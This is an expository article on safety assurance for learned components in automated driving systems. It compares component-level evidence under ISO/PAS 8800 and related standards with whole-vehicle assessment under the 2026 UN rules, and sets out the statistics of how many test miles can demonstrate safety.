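# Assuring the AI component in automated driving, apart from assessing the whole vehicle

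## Learned components and the two levels at which safety is judged

An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a driverless taxi, is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver, at least under stated conditions. Much of the software now consists of models that engineers train on recorded data, and the models' behaviour comes from that training rather than from rules that programmers wrote. A part of this kind, such as a pedestrian detector or a planner, is called a learned component.

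Engineers and regulators can judge the safety of an automated vehicle with learned components at two levels. Whole-vehicle assessment examines how the complete vehicle behaves in simulation, on a test track, on the road or in service. Component assurance gives reasons and evidence that a learned component meets its own requirements. Safety engineers disagree about how far evidence at one level can replace evidence at the other.

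### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical ADS as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and satellite positioning supply raw data. Localization combines these data with a map to work out where the vehicle is. Perception detects and classifies objects, finds the drivable area and estimates how fast other road users are moving. Prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds, planning generates the vehicle's trajectory, and control turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. This division lets engineers debug or replace one module without rebuilding the rest.

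A car with an ADS is driving at 50 km/h along a city street lined with parked cars when a pedestrian steps out between two of them. For the car to stop in time, some part of the person must first come into the sensors' view. Perception must then register a pedestrian in roughly the right place, prediction must extend that person's path across the lane, the planner must select braking, and control must apply the brakes. The car covers about 14 metres every second, so a half-second delay at any step means it travels about seven metres farther before it brakes.

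Perception is the step that depends most plainly on training. According to *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), tasks such as detecting objects in camera images are hard to specify, which makes machine learning the preferred way to implement them. Path planning in modular systems still relies mainly on rules, which often adapt poorly to the variety of real traffic, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026). In the recent end-to-end research systems that *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reviews, a learned component proposes the trajectory, and handwritten rules at most check or constrain it. The strongest recent planners on nuPlan, a planning benchmark, still combine learning with rule-based selection or refinement. But those planners receive the true positions of other road users, while a planner on the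 street has only a detector's estimates.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) outlines a system in service in the company's robotaxis. One learned component fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects and their attributes. A second, trained on both images and language, helps with rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A decoder uses the outputs of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories, which a separate onboard layer then checks.

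Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the industry used to build separate modules for pedestrians, tracking cars and traffic lights, and that Waymo has consolidated such modules into fewer, larger models. The checking layer tests trajectories against physical limits and traffic law, but Waymo describes it as "AI-based". Part of the safeguard over the learned driver may therefore also be learned, and would need evidence just as the driver does. Both documents are company blog posts, and neither gives enough detail for an outsider to test the design.

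The interface between modules can also be learned. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo's model learns how to represent each object, whereas older systems filled in attributes chosen by a programmer. The writer inferred how the model does this from a 2024 Waymo research paper. An assessor inspecting the data passed from perception to prediction may therefore find a list of numbers with no agreed meaning, unless the developer also keeps readable outputs, as Waymo does. Some developers, including Tesla, go further and train a single end-to-end network that turns sensor data into driving commands.

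### What training changes

A programmer who writes a braking rule can specify what the rule should do and check the code against that specification. Nobody can specify as completely how a pedestrian looks in an array of pixels, so developers use examples to supply what the specification can't. Under the definition in ISO/PAS 8800, the international standards document on AI in road vehicles, an AI model produces inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge". *What's Really Different with AI* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) treats the training data as an implicit specification for the perception module, so somebody has to validate the data much as they would validate a written requirement.

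*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) lists seven sources of uncertainty in a learned perception component, using pedestrian detection as an example. The paper defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider, but people may still interpret this definition differently. Developers can collect only some of the possible scenes. Distance, darkness and parked cars limit what reaches the sensors. Human labellers disagree or make mistakes. The model may have learned something other than what its developers intended. In service, it may meet scenes that the training data did not reflect, and its sensors may have shifted out of alignment.

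Some of the resulting errors are expected deviations of an algorithm from its requirements, which *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls "performance insufficiencies" and separates from hardware and software failures, or bugs. Engineers who follow the framework accept that such deviations will occur, describe them with numerical variables and later test statistically whether the vehicle can tolerate them. Suppose the detector in the street scene responds late to a person who is visible only from the chest up. The computer is working and the program is running as its developers built it, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining may fix the weakness, but it may also change how the model responds in other situations.

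Inputs that differ from the training data are a further difficulty. Nolte and colleagues explain that neural networks can approximate very complicated relations because they are highly nonlinear, but this also means that a slight change of input can change the output a great deal. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* cites earlier research showing that some learned planners copy the human driver's previous action, or rely on the car's own state of motion, instead of responding to the scene. This shortcut can score well on recorded driving, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, but it can fail when a pedestrian steps out and the car has to start braking.

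Nolte and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty comes from the open world rather than from machine learning, since any ADS, handwritten or trained, will meet situations that its developers did not foresee. They count fewer issues as specific to AI, namely whether the datasets have the right labels, balance and coverage, and the performance of models whose inner workings engineers cannot read. This usefully limits the case for component assurance, because a type of street that developers forgot is a problem for the whole vehicle before it is a problem for the detector.

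### The vocabulary of testing and argument

The operational design domain (ODD) is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the ADS is designed to operate. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. A triggering condition is a circumstance, such as glare, that turns the weakness into hazardous behaviour.

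Nolte and colleagues apply these terms to a hypothetical case that closely matches the street scene. Their ODD consists of straight inner-city roads with one lane in each direction and parking lanes alongside. The hazardous behaviour is to keep following the lane at a speed that leaves no room to brake. This behaviour results from a functional insufficiency: the vehicle cannot correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do, because the specification omitted hidden areas that might contain people. The triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. The repair adds a requirement at both levels. The vehicle needs a new competency, responding to road users it cannot yet see, and the learned component's training set must contain labelled hidden areas. A larger dataset alone would not have exposed the omission, because nobody had required the label.

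Verification checks whether a component meets its requirements, while validation checks whether those requirements achieve their purpose once the component is in the larger system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for AI systems. For example, a detector could pass verification against a requirement to find nearly all pedestrians within a given distance, but the vehicle could still fail validation because the planner needed the detections sooner. Both activities contribute to a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system or component is acceptably safe for a stated use.

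In an offline, or open-loop, test, engineers run a component on recorded or generated data, and its output does not affect what it receives next. In a closed-loop test, in simulation or on the road, the driving software's actions change its next input. Waymo compares open-loop testing to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but does not react to the car. In the pedestrian scene, a detection that comes three frames late may count as three errors among thousands of frames in an offline test. In a closed loop, the same delay means the car brakes later, and the following frames show the person closer to the bumper. Engineers naturally use offline tests for components and closed-loop tests for vehicles, but they can also put a single new detector in a simulated car and see what changes.

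### Two claims and the view against them

The argument for component assurance is that neither whole-vehicle evidence nor component evidence suffices without the other.

If a car stops for a dummy pedestrian a hundred times on a test track, its chain of modules worked every time. The result does not show whether the detector registered the dummy at once or in the last frame that still allowed a stop, or whether radar made up for something the camera system missed. A darker coat or a lower sun might leave no margin for stopping. Developers also keep changing the software. Waymo describes a continuous cycle of finding weak behaviour, retraining and validating again, so part of any driving record belongs to earlier versions of the models.

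Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show how an analysis that starts from the vehicle can overlook a learned component. Their example is hands-off driving, a driver-assistance feature that a human still supervises. Low-level perception wrongly places the car on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, and the car offers the feature where it should not operate. Because the driver remains responsible, the conventional hazard analysis puts the function in the class QM (quality management), which carries no special safety requirements. A second analysis, of functional insufficiencies, identifies a possible collision with severe injuries and calls for an assessment of the remaining risk. The example shows that a perception component can be harmful despite a low class, but not how large the danger is, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk exceeds the acceptable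 level.

The second claim has firmer support. Salay and colleagues compare two sample claims from an earlier safety-case template. The vehicle-level claim is that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. The component-level claim is that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template gives no argument that leads from the second figure to the first. The percentage does not show which images the detector got wrong, and missing a distant vehicle may be harmless while missing a nearby one may be hazardous. Errors that persist over several frames can lead the ADS to turn across oncoming traffic. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the same problem in design, where developers may tune perception to detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. Supporters of component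 assurance agree that the wider system matters. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) notes that AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about machine-learning components, treats such arguments as meaningful only within that system and its operating context.

The rival view accepts the second claim and rejects the first. On this view, the vehicle's behaviour is the proper object of assessment because the vehicle's movement is what injures people, and the choice of components is the developer's business. A pedestrian is unhurt if the car stops and at risk if it does not, whatever score the detector earned. The view draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whom *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". *Beyond Normal Accidents* explains that components can cause accidents without failing,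 by interacting in unsafe ways. Behavioural assessment is also practical because it applies equally to a car with forty modules and a car with one network.

Waymo reported in December 2025, from its own figures, that its cars had more than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over well more than 100 million driverless miles, and in 2026 it wrote that there is "no substitute" for such miles. But it also keeps object-level outputs so that it can check the system while driving, and calls its separate validation layer non-negotiable. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, links the company's decision to explain its architecture, after a period of arguing mainly from statistics, to several deadly incidents involving pets. Someone who thinks an assessor needs only the results can reply that all this concerns good engineering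 and public trust. Developers will test their components either way, so the disagreement is about whether component evidence must form part of the case for putting the vehicle on the road.

Several kinds of evidence bear on that question, and each has limits. Standards and vehicle rules set out what a manufacturer has to demonstrate at each level, but they don't prove that meeting those requirements prevents crashes. Statistical theory can set limits on what a given number of test miles supports, if its assumptions fit the traffic and the software. Worked safety cases show whether anyone can complete the argument from a detector's error rate to a vehicle's crash risk, though usually for one narrow function. Experiments can measure whether component scores predict driving performance and whether monitors catch errors, but often only in simulation. Crash rates describe the whole vehicle in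 service, while investigations and recalls can trace particular harms to particular components, but only after the harm has occurred. Interviews with engineers provide their own accounts of which methods they use and where they get stuck.

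## What standards and vehicle rules ask of each level

International standards describe in some detail the evidence a developer should gather for a learned component. The regulations that decide whether a car may use public roads focus on the complete vehicle and the manufacturer's organisation. A standard binds a manufacturer only where a law, a regulator or a customer requires it, so the evidence a company must show for the component can vary by country and contract.

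### From faults to errors without faults

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Malfunctions may be random, as when a memory chip fails, or systematic, as when a programmer's mistake affects every car with the same software. The standard assumes that the specified function is safe and guards against departures from it. It applies if a loose cable cuts off the camera just as a pedestrian steps out between parked cars, but not if the detector responds late without any malfunction.

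ISO 21448 covers that second case. It addresses the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards from functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse. Engineers look for the triggering conditions, estimate the remaining risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion, the level of risk below which the vehicle may be released. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles on which a developer can base the criterion: the new function is at least as good overall as what it replaces, its safety benefits outweigh the risks it introduces, its risk is as low as reasonably practicable, or its risk is small compared with people's ordinary background risk of death. The developer then splits the criterion into validation targets for classes of scenario and checks them in simulation, on a track or on the road. All of these steps concern the vehicle, and engineers consider the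 detector only when they trace causes back from a hazardous event.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements the two older standards and addresses the detector more directly. It covers undesired safety-related behaviour of the vehicle that results from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements", according to the scope clause reproduced by BSI, the British standards body. An AI element can be a trained model or the AI system around it. The late or missing detection in the street scene is an output insufficiency. The standard therefore covers an error in the component's output only if the error can make the vehicle behave unsafely.

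Abbaspour and colleagues summarise the lifecycle that ISO/PAS 8800 prescribes. The developer begins a safety assurance argument and derives safety requirements for the AI system. The developer then sets requirements for the dataset, designs it, analyses its safety, verifies and validates it, and maintains it. Each AI safety requirement must be traceable to the matching dataset requirement and back. After building the model, the developer tests it alone and as part of the AI system, with its pre- and post-processing steps. Validation follows once the AI system is integrated into the larger system. Monitoring continues in service, and a modified AI system must be approved again before it returns to operation.

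For the street scene, an AI safety requirement might be to detect, at 25 metres, a pedestrian who is visible only from the chest up. The linked dataset requirement would call for enough labelled images of partly hidden people at that distance, in the lighting of the ODD. If reports from the road later show that the detector misses children who step out from behind vans, the repair depends on whether the requirement left out short people, the images were missing or the model failed to learn from them. The developer can follow the links back to find out which of these happened.

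The lifecycle's inputs include functional requirements and the safety requirements that engineers have already allocated to the AI system. Somebody must therefore have already worked out, from the car's speed, brakes and planner, that 25 metres is far enough and how often a miss is tolerable. AMLAS, the method for building safety arguments about machine-learning components, starts from the same point. A developer can follow every step carefully and still be working to a requirement that is too weak for the vehicle.

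ISO/PAS 8800 is also general by design. Its scope clause focuses on machine learning but excludes the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks, and gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. A developer who uses a large model to label training images therefore needs to find guidance on that tool elsewhere, even though its labeling errors can carry over into the detector.

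Because of this generality, a certificate against ISO/PAS 8800 means little until the reader knows which product or process the certifier examined and which requirements it applied. A certificate for a development process would show that a company has procedures for data, training and testing, but not that its driving model recognises pedestrians at dusk. A certificate for a network-encryption block would not show that either, because that part does not interpret camera images.

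### Standards for the whole argument

Two further documents, UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083, deal with the complete ADS. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* considers ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for SAE Levels 3 to 5, at which the system performs the whole driving task. A Level 2 driver still supervises, while a Level 3 driver may look away but has to take over on request. UL 4600 provides a framework for a safety case covering the vehicle, the infrastructure and the company's processes. It includes guidance on autonomy functions, testing, safety culture and tool qualification; ISO/PAS 8800 offers little guidance on the last of these. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of the ADS. Under either document, the evidence for a detector would be one part of a larger argument, and the developer would have to explain how it supports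 the claim about the vehicle.

The *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), distinguishes the levels most clearly, by defining three kinds of quality. Quality in use is the quality that the complete system provides to its users. External quality is what that system needs from the machine-learning component, such as a low enough risk of harmful errors. Internal quality consists of properties that developers can examine in the component itself, such as the coverage of the data and the stability of the trained model. Developers work on internal quality to achieve external quality, which in turn supports quality in use.

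In the street scene, quality in use means that the car stops for the pedestrian. External quality means that the detector reports the person early enough, and internal quality includes enough partly hidden people in the training data. A dataset count is evidence only of internal quality, and a successful stop on a test track only of quality in use. Engineers still have to show that internal quality leads to external quality, and that external quality leads to quality in use. The guideline's scheme makes it easy to see which of these two links a developer has left out.

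### How a hazardous perception error comes out as QM

ISO 26262 bases the rigour required for a part on a hazard analysis of the vehicle, done before anyone examines the part itself. Engineers give each hazardous event a risk class and pass the resulting requirements down to the components. The class depends on three estimates. Severity runs from S1 (light or moderate injuries) through S2 (severe injuries that people will probably survive) to S3 (survival is uncertain). Exposure is the probability of being in the situation, from E1 (very low) to E4 (high). Controllability runs from C1 (simple to control) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The resulting class is either an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest), or QM, which is below ASIL A.

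| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

Adding the three class numbers reproduces the table. A sum of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, and any sum below 7 gives QM.

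Abbaspour and colleagues apply the table to the hands-off driving feature, which the car wrongly offers on a road that resembles a nearby motorway. They rate the resulting collision S2, because the injuries may be severe, and C2, because a driver can normally control the situation. They rate exposure as low, E2, and the three ratings add up to 6, which gives QM. With E3 the same collision would have been ASIL A, and with E4 ASIL B. The QM class therefore depends on an estimate of how often people drive on such roads, and not only on the driver's responsibility for the car.

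Their SOTIF analysis of the same event keeps S2 and C2 but has no column for exposure. Since severity and controllability are both above zero, ISO 21448 requires an assessment of the remaining risk. An event with low exposure can therefore fall outside the ASIL classes and still need SOTIF analysis. An event rated S1 and C1 stays at QM however often it occurs, but it needs the analysis too. Abbaspour and colleagues use a tree of causes to trace the collision to a possible hidden problem in what the model learned. They conclude that engineers must give any AI perception component a full SOTIF assessment, whatever its class. Where that assessment finds a hazard, they would also apply ISO/PAS 8800.

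The conclusion about procedure follows from the two standards. The evidence that this component is dangerous is weaker, because Abbaspour and colleagues assume the excess risk and offer no crash data or road measurements. Their employer, the chip supplier Qualcomm, has a commercial interest in how carmakers treat perception components.

The example also concerns a Level 2 feature, and its low rating depends partly on a driver being able to correct the steering. A passenger in the back seat cannot do that, so the controllability rating would rise to C3, and S2 with E2 would then give ASIL A. Abbaspour and colleagues expect greater automation to move some systems into higher classes. Some events would still be rated QM, such as a severe injury in a very rare situation (S2, E1, C3). More importantly, a higher class would not fix the weakness, because an ASIL sets requirements for protection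 against faults, and a model that mistakes one road for another may have no fault. This is a better reason for separate component analysis than the QM label, and it applies equally to a driverless taxi and a car with an attentive driver.

### From one hazard to a list of component requirements

The same paper also shows what ISO/PAS 8800 requires in practice. It starts with one broad SOTIF requirement, that the system use diverse sensing to make sure the vehicle is inside its ODD, and derives measurable requirements for the component that recognises the road.

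| Starting point | What the component, or the system around it, must do |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Lose less than 1% accuracy with satellite-position errors of 5 metres, moderate camera noise, or light to moderate rain or fog |
| Reliability | Classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time by day and night, with at most one false classification in ten hours |
| Even performance | Differ by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between wet and dry roads |
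| Safety analysis | Compute a confidence score at least five times a second, and request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if it falls below 0.80 |
| Known insufficiencies | Check sensor calibration every ten minutes, and slow to 10 km/h if the estimated position drifts more than 3 metres in 30 seconds |
| On-board and off-board measures | Combine satellite positioning, camera and radar ten times a second, and update the map every 24 hours |

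Abbaspour and colleagues present the list as a proof of concept, so the numbers are illustrative, but they still show how hard it is to write consistent requirements. If the component classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 of these to be wrong, whereas the other half of the same requirement allows one. The two figures agree only if the developer counts errors differently for each, for instance by treating a long run of wrong outputs as a single false classification. An assessor would need to know which count the test used.

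The paper then proposes to compare test results with a vehicle-level target, such as no more than one undesired event per million kilometres, and to tighten the component's requirements if the vehicle misses it. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one in 1,000 kilometres. The vehicle would then meet the target only if no more than one false classification in a thousand led to an undesired event, such as a collision. That fraction depends on the driver, the traffic and the rest of the software, and the paper does not estimate it.

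The response to drift, slowing to 10 km/h, has a different weakness. It may be sensible on an empty side road, but hands-off driving is meant for motorways, where a car at that speed is a hazard to the traffic behind. A test of the component would show that it noticed the drift and triggered the prescribed reaction in time. Engineers would discover the danger only by testing the car among other vehicles. Supporters of component assurance therefore still need whole-vehicle assessment, even where the component meets every requirement on its list.

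### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body known as WP.29, voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference. The UN Regulation, under a 1958 treaty, binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation, under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States and China, is a template, and each country decides whether and how to put it into national law. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the binding regulation as document 137 of 2026, now numbered UN Regulation No. 185. The template is document 139, Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

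The binding text can enter into force no earlier than the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on 30 July, and the regulation is adopted and enters into force after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object. Reports differ on the date. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave one about a month away, while a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected January 2027, which is consistent with the formal notice.

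Both texts are based on a safety case and a safety management system, the set of processes through which a manufacturer controls safety from design to service. According to Inside Global Tech, the manufacturer must show that the ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case. Testing should combine simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the authority audits the manufacturer's choice of scenarios to check whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. After release, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles and reports significant safety events. The vehicles must also store safety-relevant data, according to CTV News.

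Fixed tests play a smaller part in the texts than in much other vehicle regulation. According to UNECE's record of the March 2026 meeting, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley reports that the draft template sets no quantitative performance requirements and mandates no particular technology. Authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests if they doubt a claim.

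Even the human driver in the comparison is open to interpretation. Proposed guidance, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rulemaking, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. A manufacturer may model a reference driver, compare behaviour or combine several approaches, as long as it explains its choice. The guidance does not presume that any of these is better than the others, so two manufacturers could meet the same rule using different benchmarks.

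The rules are neutral about learned components. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick praised the regulation as "technology neutral" in *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). Summaries by Inside Global Tech and by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), list duties for the driving task, the users, the manufacturer, the tests, the safety case and monitoring, but neither lists a separate duty for trained models. The draft template did include a statement on artificial intelligence, since the industry associations CLEPA and OICA submitted a proposal to clarify it, *ADS* (2025). Such a statement falls far short of a required dataset analysis or a minimum standard for a detector.

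Component evidence can still enter through the safety case. A manufacturer who claims that the car will stop for half-hidden pedestrians may need detector results to support the claim, and an assessor can ask for them. The rules on simulation offer another route. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. A simulator that gives the planner the true position of every pedestrian tests the planner but not the detector. Once a manufacturer has to document that limit, the assessor has a reason to ask what evidence covers the detector.

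A technology-neutral rule need not change whenever the technology does, but it makes the assessor's job harder. If a safety case contains many test miles but little about the training data, the assessor can cite no minimum requirement and has to argue from general principles that something is missing. How much component evidence the UN rules produce will therefore depend on the skill and confidence of the authorities that apply them. The guidance meant to help those authorities was still a draft when GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles, prepared for its September 2026 session, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026).

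### National and regional rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which predates the UN Regulation, lays down EU procedures for approving the ADS of fully automated vehicles, including documentation from the manufacturer and a safety management system. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring the UN Regulation into this framework.

The EU's AI Act does little directly to fill the gap for components. It sets requirements for the data, documentation, accuracy and robustness of high-risk AI systems, but Article 2(2), in the text adopted in 2024, keeps most of them from applying directly to products under the vehicle-approval laws. The Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes later rules under those laws. Under the 2024 text, a pedestrian detector in a car has to meet the Act's data requirements only to the extent that vehicle regulators carry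 them over.

Britain set its standard at the level of driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles, with the aim that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This comparison resembles the one in the UN rules, and both can be applied without examining the software.

According to UNECE's record of the January 2026 GRVA meeting, China's representative said that the corresponding national regulation follows the draft UN template and adds more detailed provisions to suit the country's regulatory system. The United States had no federal safety rule for ADS in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In January, NHTSA asked for public comments on the template, including on its technical merit and its effect on innovation. It explained that members of the 1998 treaty are expected to start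 the adoption process, and to notify WP.29 in writing if they find they cannot incorporate the text.

### Towards rules for the learned component

WP.29 has dealt with artificial intelligence in a separate, slower line of work. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises a document that recommends validating AI systems before deployment. The document also recommends that a software update from an AI function should not significantly change a certified function unless certification resumes. This second recommendation is important for learned components because retraining can improve a detector in one situation and worsen it in another. An authority that applied it would have to decide when a retrained model counts as a significant change, which would be hard without some evidence about the model.

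The document has little legal weight. Its drafters first planned it as a resolution, then renamed it a guidance document to reflect its level of maturity. The representatives of Canada and the European Commission saw value in it but thought it unnecessary to endorse a text that would keep changing with the technology. The industry association OICA wanted it endorsed as a first foundation.

In March 2025 Britain and Germany proposed a dedicated group on AI, and WP.29 agreed to set one up. The group was to review the literature and write guidance on good practice before anyone considered further steps. The EU's representative insisted that the results should not prejudge whether countries needed binding requirements. The group's draft of April 2026, summarised in UNECE's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers perception, planning, motion control and end-to-end systems. It sorts risks by five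 stages of a model's life: specification, architecture and training, data management, verification and validation, and monitoring in use. These stages are much the same as those in ISO/PAS 8800. The draft also notes that existing regulations may need to be evaluated to deal with how AI is tested and updated.

A second phase of work on the ADS rules could include such changes. The drafting group has asked for authority to amend both UN texts in at least two rounds, with intermediate proposals due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The request covers the suitability of the existing provisions in general and does not commit the group to any requirement for learned components.

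## How much whole-vehicle testing can prove, by statistics

Under the UN rules, a manufacturer can include test miles in its safety case, and an assessor must then judge how much those miles prove. For deaths, which are rare even with human drivers, the assessor can largely work this out with a short calculation.

### Driving without a fatal crash

Suppose that a car has the same small probability F of a fatal crash in every mile, and that what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The probability of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−nF) when F is small. After n clean miles, the 95% upper confidence bound on F is the value that makes this probability 5%. Setting e^(−nF) equal to 0.05 gives nF ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/n. A million clean miles therefore support a claim of at most three fatal crashes per million miles. The 95% confidence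 level means that a car with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this clean record.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this bound to American roads. In 2013, 32,719 people died in traffic there, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries and crashes are more common, so the bound requires far fewer miles for them, about 3.9 million without a reported injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash.

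A record with no deaths is the cheapest case. Other claims about the fatality rate, also at 95% confidence, cost much more.

| Claim about fatalities | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after a record with no deaths | 275 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an even chance of detecting the difference | 5 billion |
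| 20% better, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion |
| 5% better, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 215 billion |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. Google's test fleet had then covered about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, now reports more than 200 million driverless miles, so distances of this order are now achievable. But a company accumulates them in service, with passengers and pedestrians exposed to a risk not yet known, and it gets the evidence after deciding to release. Releasing in stages partly addresses this problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues that ties each stage of deployment to a conservative prediction of failure-free operation, which limits the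 risk while there is still little evidence.

Assuming that miles are independent also makes the result look stronger than it is. A tester learns less from a thousand miles around the same dry streets than from a thousand miles drawn from the whole ODD. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models one form of dependence by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails given that the previous run failed.

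### What the assessor believes beforehand

The problem predates automated driving. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discussed aircraft software, which was usually required to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. (For human drivers at 25 miles per hour, the fatality rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.) They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as results come in. An assessor who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for *t* hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failure. Such an assessor would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds of a billion more.

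A stronger initial belief that the system is reliable shortens the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. In one example, an assessor has 1,000 hours for testing and wants to conclude that the system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. The assessor must already practically believe this before the test begins.

Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because testing finds the frequent faults early and those that remain are rare and slow to find. In the test data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a command-and-control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

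Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, calculated how much a prior belief about a car's safety adds to the evidence from road tests. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only one statement of belief from the assessor instead of a complete probability distribution. For example, the assessor could be 90% confident, before any road test, that the car meets an engineering goal of a fatality rate 100 times lower than the human one. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the car. If the tests produce no fatalities, that distribution puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate, where ruling it out takes the most fatality-free miles.

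The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is good enough and wants 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence, so the clean miles must multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. A car at the goal would almost certainly have a clean record over the distances involved, while a car at the human rate F has a probability of e^(−nF) of a clean record over n miles. So nF has to reach the natural logarithm of 2.1, about 0.75, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. A sceptical assessor who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, must multiply the odds by 171 to reach 19 to 1, which takes 476 million miles.

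After 43 deaths, RAND's method needs about 5 billion miles to support a death rate 20% lower than the human one, while the conservative method, because of the same caution, needs 79 billion. Even a record with no deaths cannot persuade an assessor using the conservative method that the car is better than its engineering goal, because the assessor's starting belief assigns no probability to a lower rate.

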